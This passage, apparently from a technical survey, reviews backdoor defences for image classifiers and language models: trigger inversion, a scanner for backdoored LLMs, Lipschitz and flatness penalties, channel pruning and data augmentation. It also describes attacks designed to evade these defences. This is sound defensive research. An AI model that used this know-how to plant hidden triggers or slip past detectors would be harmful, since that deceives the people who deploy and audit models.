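The first term penalises vectors that leave their class, the second penalises an average that has not reached the other class, and the third keeps the group close together. The defender repeats the search from several random starts for every pair of classes, because the result can depend on the start. The defender then retrains the model on examples from any pockets found, using the right labels. The team reports that this detected and removed the backdoors from four attacks of this type, so a search can find a narrow region if it looks for the right shape.

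The same search would probably miss the neurons in stealth attacks. Such a neuron fires on one side of a hyperplane, and the average of points on the other side is also on the other side. So five vectors that don't activate the neuron can't surround one that does, at least in the layer that feeds into the neuron.

*CLEAR* shows that pockets exist but does not report their radius. The best evidence on their size is still the face-recognition experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which the trigger covered a narrow region around one photograph.

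### Smoothing the network before the search

Gradient search on an ordinary network often ends in patterns that look like random noise. Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, found that smoothing the network first makes the trigger much easier to recover. Their method, SmoothInv, replaces the network's output F(x) with its average over N noisy copies of the image:

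G(x) = (1/N)·Σ F(x + δᵢ).

G averages the network's output over 40 noisy copies of its input. Starting from a single clean image x, the search looks for a change p that minimises −log G(x + p)ₜ, where G(x + p)ₜ is the probability of class t. It needs no mask, and a fixed limit on the length of p replaces the size penalty. Averaging removes small dips that would trap an ordinary search, but preserves features that survive noise, including the trigger if the network has learned it well.

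The defender identifies the attacker's target class by adding each recovered change to other images. A change usually works on them too if it was found for the target class, but rarely if it was found for any other. This method identified the right class in all four networks that Sun and Kolter tested.

The table shows how often each pattern worked when the search was given one clean image and the target class. The last two columns show results from the same search, first without smoothing and then with it.

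| Planted trigger | Original trigger | Neural Cleanse | No smoothing | SmoothInv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon, 1,126 pixels | 100% | 12.2% | 36.0% | 88.0% |
| Square, 900 pixels | 54.0% | 16.0% | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Pattern of 9 pixels | 99.3% | 0% | 84.1% | 99.5% |
| Single pixel | 79.7% | 0% | 84.9% | 99.5% |

The comparison puts Neural Cleanse at a disadvantage because it normally works from many images, and SmoothInv's results use the best of eight settings for each starting image. Still, smoothing clearly helped. In three of the four networks, the recovered pattern worked better than the original, as in the experiment by Qiao and colleagues.

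SmoothInv's success with a one-pixel trigger doesn't mean that it can find a single-point trigger. These images contain 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.12 moves the whole image by a distance of about 47, but it moves any one pixel by only about 0.2. A one-pixel trigger is affected only by the small shift. A trigger that is one complete image is affected by the full shift, so nearly every noisy copy would fall outside a narrow trigger region, and the average over the copies would contain no trace of the trigger.

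An attacker might therefore try to evade SmoothInv by making the trigger fail under noise. Sun and Kolter trained networks with this aim and found that doing so weakened the attack. The ASR fell from 99.3% to 92.6% for the nine-pixel pattern and from 79.7% to 45.8% for the single pixel. The patterns SmoothInv recovered from the nine-pixel network still worked 88.8% of the time.

### Partial and altered phrases in language models

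For a trigger phrase, the measurement comparable to a radius is how often the backdoor still activates when someone shortens, rearranges or rewrites the phrase.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft tested fragments of a trigger consisting of the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. In their smallest model, a vertical bar alone was enough to activate the backdoor. Other models responded to words with similar meanings. The team concludes that how much a trigger can vary and still work depends on the model.

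How wide a trigger is also depends on the kind of alteration. *BadEngram* (2026) reports tests of a backdoor in a language model's memory component. The complete trigger worked 96.6% of the time, and moving it earlier or later in the input made little difference. The first five tokens alone worked 79.8% of the time, but reversing or shuffling the tokens reduced the rate to about 0.1%. By contrast, the three Latin words in the study by Kulumba and colleagues worked in nearly any order.

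In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), the trigger was "James Bond". The order of the words mattered, and each word had some effect alone. "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" also activated the backdoor, though less often. The paper attributes this to the closeness of the words' embeddings, so in this case the trigger region extends some distance around the original vectors.

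How widely a trigger generalizes can depend as much on its wording as on the model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares two triggers planted through LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights used for fine-tuning. One trigger contained the rare token "RFC". The model came to rely mainly on that token and also responded to a range of related text. The other trigger had no such token, and the model responded only to variants of it. This narrower trigger was also less reliable, with a mean attack success rate of 0.79, compared with 1.00 for the "RFC" trigger with the same number of poisoned examples. Two triggers are too few for a general rule, but they show that a successful test of fuzziness on one trigger is weak evidence about the next.

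*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports even wider effects. Moving the trigger within the prompt hardly mattered, and words the attacker had never used as triggers also led to harmful answers. However, poisoning may have weakened the models' refusals in general, so the other words may have worked for reasons unrelated to the trigger.

### Searching for a trigger phrase

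Hughes, Xing and colleagues encountered this ambiguity in tests they described on the forum LessWrong in 2026. They backdoored six language models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to answer harmful requests when a single-token trigger was present. Most of the models showed no sign of the behaviour without the trigger, so their trigger regions aren't wide enough to include ordinary harmful requests, but other tokens might still set off the behaviour.

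To check other tokens, the team added about 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers, one at a time, to harmful prompts. The planted trigger usually scored high, but so did many other strings, and in one model the planted trigger ranked only around the middle. The backdoored models were also more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals without any backdoor, so some of the successful tokens may have been jailbreaks.

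Gradient search had the same problem. The team used GCG, which builds a string of tokens by following the model's gradients towards a chosen behaviour. It found strings that made the models comply with harmful requests, but never the planted trigger. The team then measured curvature, or how quickly the gradient itself changes, to estimate how sharply each token altered the model's reliance on the weights responsible for refusals. This recovered the trigger 42% of the time. The defender had to know what the backdoor did, which Hughes and colleagues consider a necessary assumption for any defence.

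Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid gradients and rely on memorisation. Their scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and generates text with 510 different settings. Backdoored models often respond with poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. It extracts strings that recur in this text.
3. It scores each string on three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt pays little attention to it, the output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from the model's normal answer.
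4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the answers drastically.

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and none of 13 clean models. It also flagged five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. In one of these, the string it recovered worked but did not resemble the real trigger. All 41 fixed-sentence models had the same trigger, so the scanner was tested on few triggers. With only 13 clean models, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

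A tolerant trigger is easier for the scanner to find, since part of the phrase may be enough to expose the backdoor. But the scanner depends mainly on the model having memorised the phrase, and a stealth edit involves no poisoned examples, so the model has none to reproduce. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner may miss triggers planted to identify a model's owner, and that it works best when the backdoor's output is fixed. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inexact versions of its trigger.

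Triggers defined by meaning are harder to recover than fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested whether the Harry Potter backdoor would show up in text that a backdoored model generated freely. The paper's method ranked the 512 texts by suspicion and placed the one about Harry Potter second, between two meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic. A person reading the list might notice the topic, but the ranking alone wouldn't identify it. The test used simple sampling, not the full Microsoft scanner.

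Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for internal vectors that produced the backdoor's behaviour without the trigger, then interpreted those vectors by comparing them with known features of the model. This recovered the meaning of the trigger in toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Do learned triggers overfit a single point?

A learned backdoor is overfitting in the sense that the network has learned from a few examples a rule with no basis in the real task, but its trigger need not be a single point. The trigger's width depends largely on what the poisoned examples have in common. Pictures with the same patch differ in everything else, so the simplest rule that fits them ignores everything but the patch. The same is true of prompts that share a phrase. If one token of the phrase is rare elsewhere, that token predicts the attacker's answer about as well as the whole phrase.

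Copies of one picture are different because the network can fit them with a small region of input space. "Overfits a single point" therefore fairly describes poisoning aimed at one image, as long as the point is allowed some width. The description is wrong for ordinary patches and for most of the phrases tested, although triggers such as the one without a rare token can be fairly selective. None of these experiments found a learned trigger as exact as the ones an attacker can write into the weights.

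## Smoothness penalties and what they rule out

A very narrow trigger needs a small margin or a steep function, so a defender might try to get rid of such triggers by keeping the network's Lipschitz constant, L, low.

### How far away and how wide a trigger must be

For any input x, let s(x) be the score of the attacker's target class minus the score of the correct class. The network prefers the target when s is positive. Suppose that s is −a on a clean image x and +b on its triggered version x′, where a and b are both positive. Adding the trigger then raises s by a + b. Because s can rise by at most L per unit of distance, a + b ≤ L·‖x′ − x‖, and so

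‖x′ − x‖ ≥ (a + b)/L.

The same reasoning applies around the triggered image. At another point y, s can have fallen by at most L times the distance from x′:

s(y) ≥ b − L·‖y − x′‖.

The right-hand side is positive whenever y is closer to x′ than b/L, so every such point also sets off the backdoor. (With more than two classes, b has to be the target's lead over its closest rival, and L has to hold for the target's lead over each of them.)

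If a = 3, b = 1 and L = 2, the trigger must move the image by a distance of at least 2, and the backdoor works everywhere within 0.5 of the triggered image. For that region to have a radius of only 0.01, L must be at least 100.

A bound on L therefore excludes only triggers that are narrow or close to a clean input. In the two-pixel picture, opposite corners of the square are only 1.41 apart, so with these margins and L = 2 no backdoor could exist. But in the space of 32-by-32 colour images, opposite corners are 55 apart. A faint pattern that changes every value by 0.1 moves such an image by 5.5, and a 3×3 patch moves it by up to 5.2. Both distances are large enough for a smooth network to learn these changes as triggers.

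Excluding the patch with the same a and b would require lowering L below 0.77, which would also affect the real task. Two clean photographs of different classes, each classified with a margin of 3, would then have to be at least 7.8 apart. The network would have to classify closer pairs with smaller margins or get some of them wrong.

A limit on L also does little without a lower limit on the margins. Dividing all the scores by 100 divides L, a and b by 100 too, but leaves every answer and every trigger region unchanged. An attacker can also accept a small lead. With L = 2 and b = 0.02, the radius can again be as small as 0.01. The defender could have the network give no answer whenever the leading class is ahead by less than 1. Any trigger that still got an answer would then lie in a region of radius at least 0.5 where the target class leads, although the network would give no answer in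 part of that region.

### Why the bound is loose for deep networks

Computing L exactly is impractical for a large network, so researchers usually work with an upper bound. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, give the standard one, which multiplies the contributions of the layers:

L ≤ σ(W₁)·σ(W₂)·…·σ(W_K).

Here σ(W), the spectral norm, is the largest factor by which the weight matrix W can stretch a vector. The ReLUs between the layers add no further stretching, because a ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs.

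This bound assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they change nothing, so the true constant is 1, but the bound is 100. The error can grow with every layer. If each of 18 layers can at most double a vector's length, the bound is 262,144. With b = 1, it guarantees a radius of only 0.000004, about a thousandth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. The real network may be far smoother than the bound implies.

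Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm during training. Every factor in the product is then 1, and so is the bound. However, each layer can no longer stretch any direction, including those the task depends on, so the margins shrink. Zheng and colleagues suspected that controlling the constant of the whole network was too strict, and looked at individual parts instead.

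### What changes when the input is text

The bound also applies to language models, but it concerns vectors, and a user can enter only tokens. Suppose the embeddings of any two tokens are at least 1 apart. With b = 1 and L = 2, the guaranteed region extends 0.5 around the embeddings of the triggering prompt and contains no other prompt. A model that meets this smoothness limit could therefore still have exactly one prompt that triggers its backdoor.

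The minimum distance between clean and triggered inputs doesn't help either. Inserting one word at the start of a prompt shifts every later token by at least one position. If this changes 100 embeddings by at least 1 each, the Euclidean distance between the two prompts is at least 10, although a reader would hardly notice the difference. Standard attention, which language models use to combine information from different tokens, also has no finite Lipschitz constant unless its inputs are bounded.

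These gaps between tokens don't matter if the attacker can feed vectors directly into the model. The bound then applies in full, and a smooth model cannot have a confident single-point trigger in its embedding space. Layer-consistency penalties for language models likewise act on latent vectors instead of tokens.

### Penalising the slope at the training examples

A gentler approach than bounding L everywhere is to penalise steepness where the training data lies. A Jacobian penalty adds up the squares of the derivatives of every output with respect to every input. A close relative, the input-gradient penalty, uses only the gradient of the loss ℓ:

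J(w) = E[ℓ] + (κ/2)·E‖∇ₓℓ‖².

E is the average over the training examples, w stands for the weights, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. Granziol (2026) studies this penalty in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* and points out that adversarial training, to a first approximation, penalises the length of the same gradient.

Neither penalty bounds L, because a narrow spike between the training examples adds nothing to either one. The input-gradient penalty can also be small at a training example where the network's scores change steeply with the input. If the network predicts the example's training label with near certainty, the loss there is close to its minimum and almost flat. A poisoned example that the network has learned well may therefore add very little to the penalty.

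Granziol's theory describes a similar effect in kernel ridge regression, a method that predicts from weighted similarities to the training examples and is often used as a mathematical model of very wide networks. Suppose that m poisoned examples with the label y = 1 sit close together at a point ζ. If the similarity k is 1 for identical inputs, they shift the prediction at a trigger input x₀ by

Δf = k(x₀, ζ)·m/(c + m),

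where c depends on the ordinary regularisation. With c = 10, ten poisoned examples produce half of the largest possible shift, and 90 produce nine-tenths of it. Granziol then takes similarity to fall with the distance r between x₀ and ζ as exp(−r²/2ℓ₀²), where the length scale ℓ₀ sets how far the influence of an example spreads. The main curvature that the poison adds to the loss at x₀ is

(r²/ℓ₀⁴)·(Δf)².

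With 90 poisoned examples and ℓ₀ = 1, a trigger input at a distance of 1 has a shift of 0.55 and a curvature of 0.30. At a distance of 0.1, which Granziol calls the near-clone regime, the shift rises to 0.90 and the curvature falls to 0.008. The poison creates a bump about as wide as ℓ₀, and the trigger input lies near the top, where the surface is almost flat. A defender who looked for sharp curvature would therefore miss the more effective attack. The low curvature fits the flat surroundings that Grosse and colleagues measured around triggered images.

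Real networks seem to produce near-clones in their latent spaces. In a CIFAR-10 network with 1% of its data poisoned, the average latent vectors of the nine other classes were 5.1 to 6.2 away from the target class's average. Adding the trigger reduced these distances to between 1.1 and 1.8.

Within the kernel model, Granziol proves that a stronger penalty always reduces the capacity to fit the training data, whether clean or poisoned. The penalty also acts like an increase in ℓ₀. Granziol infers from this that near-clones become rarer, which looks backwards, because a given distance r is smaller relative to a larger ℓ₀. The protection more likely comes from the lost capacity. A larger ℓ₀ should also make any surviving trigger region wider, as the Lipschitz argument suggests.

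The experiments used 110-layer residual networks and a small L-shaped patch as the trigger. The table shows runs with 2% of the training data poisoned and the images randomly cropped and flipped. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Penalty strength κ | Accuracy, 90 epochs | ASR, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | ASR, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
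| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

After 90 epochs, the strongest penalty had nearly disabled the backdoor, but accuracy was almost six points lower than with the weakest. Longer training restored much of the accuracy but also most of the backdoor. At an accuracy of about 79%, the attack success rate (ASR) was 72% after short training with the middle penalty and 71% after long training with the strongest. Granziol reports that extra training improves the trade-off, but at an ASR of 82% it raised accuracy by only 1.4 points. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's further claim that penalties and augmentation together make networks immune to poisoning.

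Crops and flips greatly increased the share of poisoned data that the attacker needed when combined with the penalty, but did little without it. As the share of poisoned data grew, the patch attack became effective before the direction of greatest curvature began to resemble the trigger, so curvature was a late warning sign. A trigger that slightly warps the whole image showed up more readily in that direction, as a grid pattern, even with 0.1% of the data poisoned.

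### Pruning the most sensitive channels

Zheng and colleagues apply the Lipschitz bound to a network after training. They examine its channels, the separate maps of features that each layer of an image network computes. For channel k in layer l, the bound is

‖w_k‖·σ(W₁)·…·σ(W_{l−1}),

where w_k holds the weights leading into the channel. All channels in a layer share the product of the earlier norms, so comparing them requires only the first factor. This avoids much of the looseness problem, since a common factor can't change the ranking, however inflated it is.

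The method computes a norm for every channel and deletes the channels whose norm is more than u standard deviations above their layer's average. It needs no images and took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor. It is based on the observation that, in a network with a BadNets trigger, the channels that reacted most strongly to the trigger tended to have unusually high norms.

Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10 networks, the average attack success rate fell from 98.7% to 2.8%, and accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the attack success rate fell from 97.5% to 1.9%, and accuracy fell from 63.4% to 62.4%. The attack that was hardest to stop on both datasets generates a different trigger for each image. It still worked 9.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 8.7% of the time on Tiny ImageNet.

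The choice of u matters more than these averages suggest. Zheng and colleagues used 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet, and the best value for one other architecture was about 9. They recommend 3 to 4 in general. A defender who does not have the trigger can measure when pruning begins to hurt clean accuracy but cannot tell whether it has removed the backdoor.

Pruning outliers also leaves no useful bound on the rest of the network. A channel's norm alone is not very informative, because a ReLU network can compute the same function with smaller weights into a neuron and larger weights out of it. An attacker can also spread a backdoor over many channels, which may leave no outlier to prune.

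The method might still catch some hand-written triggers. Some of the neurons that Tyukin and colleagues added had very steep outputs. If that steepness came from the weights leading into a neuron, the neuron's norm would probably stand out. This is a guess, because Zheng's team tested only backdoors that networks had learned in training.

### Resetting neurons that behave linearly

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Training with More Confidence*, look for linearity instead of steepness. They prove that if a patch works on every image, and no other pattern works, the trigger region is a single flat surface containing exactly the images with that patch. In the two-pixel picture, that surface is the horizontal line at height 0.8. They call it a hyperplane, although strictly a hyperplane fixes only one number and a 3×3 colour patch fixes 27.

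The theorem describes an ideal case, because a continuous network can't have a trigger region with no thickness. In tests on two-dimensional data, the trigger regions were bands around the ideal line, and they became more precise as the share of poisoned data grew.

A network built from ReLUs can produce such flat regions when many neurons stay on the same side of their thresholds, because a ReLU that is always on simply passes its input along. The team's training method, NONE, short for non-linearity, tries to break this up. It repeats four steps:

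1. It trains the network in the ordinary way and records every neuron's values on the training data.
2. It flags neurons whose values fall almost entirely on one side of the threshold.
3. For each flagged neuron, it splits the values into a lower and a higher group, treats the lower group as normal, and discards training examples whose values lie far outside it.
4. It resets the flagged neurons to fresh starting values and resumes training.

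Over a range of attacks, datasets and architectures, NONE reduced the average attack success rate from 93.3% to 1.9%. The best of four competing defences left it at 30.3%. On CIFAR-10, NONE found more than 98% of the poisoned examples, and more than 98% of the examples it discarded were poisoned. When there was no attack, it lowered accuracy by an average of 2.3 points.

NONE did much worse against large patches. On 32×32 images, the ASR after training was 1.1% for a 3×3 patch, 5.2% for 9×9, 32.3% for 15×15 and 99.8% for 20×20. Wang and colleagues consider the largest patch impractical because people would notice it, but the trend is worrying for defence against narrow triggers. A 20×20 patch fixes 1,200 of the image's 3,072 numbers, so it comes closer than a small patch to specifying a complete image. A trigger that fixes all 3,072 has no extended flat region of the kind the theorem describes.

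The method also had limited success against natural backdoors, which are patterns that act as triggers in networks trained on clean data. It reduced their average attack success rate only from 71% to 41%.

NONE makes a network less linear, which doesn't make it less steep, since a linear function can have any slope. It is therefore not a smoothness method in the Lipschitz sense. A penalty on curvature would do the opposite of NONE and push the network to be more linear, because a linear function has no curvature.

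### Flatness in the weights

Another family of defences limits how fast the loss changes with the weights rather than with the input. Researchers call a trained network flat if small changes to its weights hardly affect its loss on a given set of data, and sharp if they affect it a lot. "Smoothness" can mean either flatness or a loss that changes slowly with the input.

The usual starting point is fine-tuning, which means training the suspect model further on clean data. This often fails because the model already fits clean data well, so the gradients are tiny and the weights barely move. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, replaced the ordinary objective with one that looks for the worst nearby weights:

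min over w of max over ε of ℓ(w + ε), with ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ.

T contains the absolute values of the weights, so larger weights may change by more, and ρ sets the overall limit. At each step, the method, FT-SAM, estimates the small change ε that would raise the clean loss most. It then computes the gradient at the changed weights and uses it to update the original ones. The team let larger weights change by more because it had observed that neurons involved in a backdoor tend to have larger norms.

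The table gives averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and eight on Tiny ImageNet. The defender had clean data equal to 5% of the training set.

| Dataset | Measure | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ASR | 95.7% | 38.8% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 91.2% | 91.8% | 92.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ASR | 89.6% | 41.8% | 1.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Accuracy | 56.4% | 55.8% | 52.2% |

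The average for ordinary fine-tuning combines very different results. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 1.7% when the trigger was a simple patch, but left it at 82.2% when the trigger was a whole image blended faintly into each photograph. FT-SAM reduced the ASR for the blended trigger to 4.9%.

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, measured sharpness directly, using the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. This eigenvalue gives the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Backdoored networks ended training in sharper regions of the loss than clean ones. The team suggests this happens because backdoored networks have to learn two different sets of data.

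Computing the Hessian at every step would be too slow, so their method, FIP, penalises the trace of the Fisher information matrix F. This trace is the average squared length of the gradient of the log-probability that the network gives the correct label. The full objective is

ℓ(θ) + η₁·Tr(F) + (η₂/2)·Σ F̄ᵢᵢ(θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ)².

θ stands for the weights, θ̄ for their original values, and η₁ and η₂ for the strengths of the two penalties. F̄ is the Fisher matrix of the original model on clean data. The last term discourages changes to weights that matter for clean predictions. A fast version adjusts only the singular values of each weight matrix, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches inputs along its main directions. In one example layer, it tunes 256 numbers instead of 819,200.

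Over 14 attacks on CIFAR-10, FIP reduced the ASR by an average of 95.9 points and accuracy by 2.3. In the same tests, FT-SAM reduced the ASR by 94.3 points and accuracy by 4.5, a larger accuracy loss than in its own paper. The defender had 500 clean images here, against 2,500 in the table above, which may explain part of the difference. FIP also worked on a machine-translation model with trigger words. The score for producing the attacker's output fell from 99.2 to 3.0, while translation quality on clean text fell only from 27.0 to 26.6.

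It is less clear how much of this success comes from flatness. For one network with a BadNets trigger, the largest eigenvalue fell from 574 to 2.8 as the backdoor disappeared. But fine-tuning the singular values removed most of the backdoor even without the flatness term. When Karim and colleagues dropped that term and kept everything else, the average ASR over eight attacks was 4.6%, compared with 1.5% for the full method.

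### Why flatness puts no limit on the trigger region

A two-weight example shows why sharpness cannot determine the width of a trigger. The function v·max(0, u·x) is the same for u = 1 and v = 1 as for u = 100 and v = 0.01, so any trigger region is also the same. However, in the second version the output is 100 times as sensitive to a small change in v. FT-SAM adjusts for the size of each weight, which reduces this problem, but flatness still doesn't measure how the output changes with the input.

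Weight space and input space are partly linked. A small change to the first layer's weights can have the same effect on the network's output for a particular image as a small change to the image itself. A network that is flat in those weights should therefore be fairly stable around the clean images used to measure flatness, but a trigger can lie far from all of those images, where this argument does not apply.

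The problem is worst for single-point triggers written into the weights. If the added neuron outputs zero on every clean image, the clean loss stays flat under small changes to its weights, so neither FT-SAM nor the Fisher penalty produces a gradient that would change them. The fast version of FIP might alter the neuron incidentally, because each singular value affects a whole matrix. Fine-tuning could also break the trigger if changes to earlier layers moved its latent vector out of the neuron's half-space. The published tests of FT-SAM and FIP used triggers that work on many images, so they don't measure how often either effect would occur.

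Karim's team also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and adds a flatness penalty when training the backdoored model. As the penalty grew, the ASR before any defence fell from 100% to 76%. After purification it was 7.0%, compared with 1.9% for the ordinary attack, and clean accuracy was 85.7% instead of 89.3%. FIP still removed most of the backdoor, but the model had kept a working backdoor despite being trained for flatness. The team acknowledges that FIP has no theoretical guarantee of removal.

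More recent attacks are designed to evade such defences. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) found that most earlier attacks disguised their triggers in the input or in latent space but left conspicuous traces in the weights. The paper's own attack, Grond, also hides those traces and outperformed earlier attacks against four defences based on pruning and five based on fine-tuning. The low attack success rates reported for pruning and fine-tuning may therefore be partly due to testing them against attacks that were not designed to evade them.

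## Invariance training and how it can erase or widen a trigger

Invariance training is more selective than a smoothness penalty, because it restricts only how the network responds to chosen changes to the input. Its effect on a backdoor depends on what those changes do to the trigger.

### Two ways to ask for the same answer

For a network f, an input x with label y and a randomly chosen change T, the general objective is

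E[ℓ(f(x), y)] + λ·E[d(f(x), f(T(x)))].

The first term is the ordinary loss. In the second, d measures the difference between the outputs for x and for its changed copy, and λ sets how much that difference counts.

Data augmentation has no separate penalty. It trains on T(x) in place of x, keeps the label, and minimises E[ℓ(f(T(x)), y)]. The penalty is still there implicitly, as squared error shows:

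E‖f(T(x)) − y‖² = ‖f̄(x) − y‖² + E‖f(T(x)) − f̄(x)‖².

The averages are over the changes T, and f̄(x) is the average output for the changed copies of x. The last term measures how much the outputs differ across the copies. If the target is 1 and the network outputs 0.9 for one copy and 0.5 for another, the average loss is 0.13. Of this, 0.09 arises because the average output is 0.7 instead of 1, and 0.04 because the two outputs differ.

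The penalty compares two outputs, so it needs no label for T(x). Augmentation gives T(x) the label of x, even if an attacker chose that label.

### What a change does to a poisoned image

Suppose a training set holds 50,000 images in ten equal classes, one of which is "cat". An attacker has stamped a patch on 1,000 images from the other nine classes and relabelled them "cat". The defender augments the data with a random change that removes the patch 70% of the time.

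In each epoch, about 700 of the poisoned images appear without the patch, which leaves ordinary photographs of dogs and trucks with the wrong label (label noise). They make up 1.6% of the 44,700 patch-free images from those nine classes, so a network that learns general rules will mostly ignore them.

The other 300 still show the patch, and all of them have the label "cat". No image with the patch has a different label, so the patch still predicts "cat" perfectly. Grosse and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST networks learned a trigger from about 250 poisoned images, so 300 could well be enough. The change is also applied at random in each epoch, so over 100 epochs each poisoned image appears with its patch about 30 times. This kind of augmentation shows the network the trigger less often but may well leave the backdoor working.

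An explicit penalty opposes the trigger more directly. Let p be the network's score for "cat" on a patched image, and suppose that the clean data holds the score at 0 once the patch is gone. With squared errors, each poisoned image contributes

(1 − p)² + 0.7·λ·p²,

which is smallest at p = 1/(1 + 0.7λ). The score is 0.59 for λ = 1 and 0.32 for λ = 3. Under augmentation, p = 1 costs nothing. The calculation is generous to the defender, because a real network could also satisfy the penalty by memorising the 1,000 poisoned images and calling them cats with or without the patch.

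If the change only moves the patch, all 1,000 images keep both patch and label. Both methods then train the network to answer "cat" wherever the patch lands, which widens the trigger. A shift of up to four pixels in each direction can put a patch that starts well inside the picture in any of 81 places. Blurring and noise have a similar effect. In the two-pixel picture, changing the second pixel by up to 0.1 either way widens the line at height 0.8 into a band from 0.7 to 0.9.

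In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks on a 3×3 patch that was always in the same corner. Moving the patch by two or three pixels at test time cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the patch also weakened the attack, but brightening it did not. When they randomly transformed the poisoned images before training, the trigger became much more tolerant of such changes and got past defences that transform images at inference. A defender who augments poisoned data with flips and shifts may unknowingly make the trigger more tolerant in the same way. This fits Granziol's finding that crops and flips alone did little against a patch.

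A trigger that is one complete image has no separate part that image changes could remove. If a poisoned copy of it is in the training set, training on slightly changed versions of that copy makes the network react to similar images too, much as the five noisy copies did in Chen and colleagues' face-recognition experiment. If an attacker has written a neuron directly into the weights, and it stays at zero on the defender's images and their changed copies, an invariance penalty provides no gradient to alter it, as with the flatness penalties.

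### Cutting and mixing images

Some augmentations combine two training images. Mixup overlays them:

x̂ = a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂, with label ŷ = a·y₁ + (1 − a)·y₂.

CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. If a rectangle from a picture of a truck covers a quarter of a picture of a deer, the label is three-quarters deer and one-quarter truck.

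*Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) tested both against 4×4 patches on CIFAR-10. The patches were added to training images of the target class, which kept their correct labels. The attack succeeded if the patch then made the network classify images of another class as the target class. The table gives averages over 20 runs from the extended study, *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021).

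| Training | Accuracy, 10% of class patched | ASR, 10% of class patched | Accuracy, whole class patched | ASR, whole class patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3% | 45.6% | 85.0% | 98.3% |
| Mixup | 94.4% | 23.9% | 85.3% | 99.8% |
| CutMix | 95.1% | 7.0% | 94.2% | 14.1% |

When the whole target class was patched, ordinary training lost about nine points of accuracy. That class makes up a tenth of the test set, so the network had apparently learned the patch instead of the class. CutMix restored the accuracy and removed most of the backdoor, but the size of the effect is uncertain because CutMix left the ASR at 36% in the earlier study, which averaged only four runs.

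The two methods have different effects because they treat the patch differently. Mixup leaves the whole patch visible, though fainter, and the label still includes a share of the target class. CutMix can cut the patch apart or cover it, so the network has to learn the class from other features. It can also paste the patch onto another image. A 4×4 patch covers only 1.6% of a 32×32 image, so if a small rectangle carries it onto a picture of a deer, the label stays almost entirely "deer" and the network trains on the patch with almost none of the attacker's label.

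This second effect depends on the size of the rectangle. *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2024) warns that a variant of CutMix that pastes only the most influential region may carry complete triggers into clean images. If that region is large, the mixed image also receives a large share of the attacker's label. The paper's alternative, AttentionMix, blends the region with the image underneath so that the trigger doesn't stay intact.

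The pasted material also matters. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, poisoned 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data with either a noisy checkerboard or a Firefox logo. Pasting random noise patches during training reduced the checkerboard's ASR from 69.9% to 29.8%, but the logo's only from 79.7% to 66.1%. Pasting pieces of other training images, as CutMix does, reduced both to about 26% and lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Networks trained on noise patches had learned to ignore noise, but this carried over poorly to the logo.

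These tests used correctly labelled images, which make the defender's task easier. A network can recognise a patched cat by its ears and fur, so it can fit the label without using the patch. To fit the label "cat" on a patched dog, it must use the patch or memorise the picture. Gao, Wu and colleagues report in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that mixup and CutMix weakened patch attacks with correct labels but gave far from satisfactory results when the labels were wrong.

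Mixup is more useful when the trigger is a single photograph. Borgnia and colleagues tested it against Witches' Brew, an attack that slightly alters 1% of the training images so that the network misclassifies one chosen, unaltered picture. They hoped that mixing would remove small pockets where the network predicts the wrong class. Training the network to give the halfway point between two images a half-and-half label leaves less room for such a pocket around either image.

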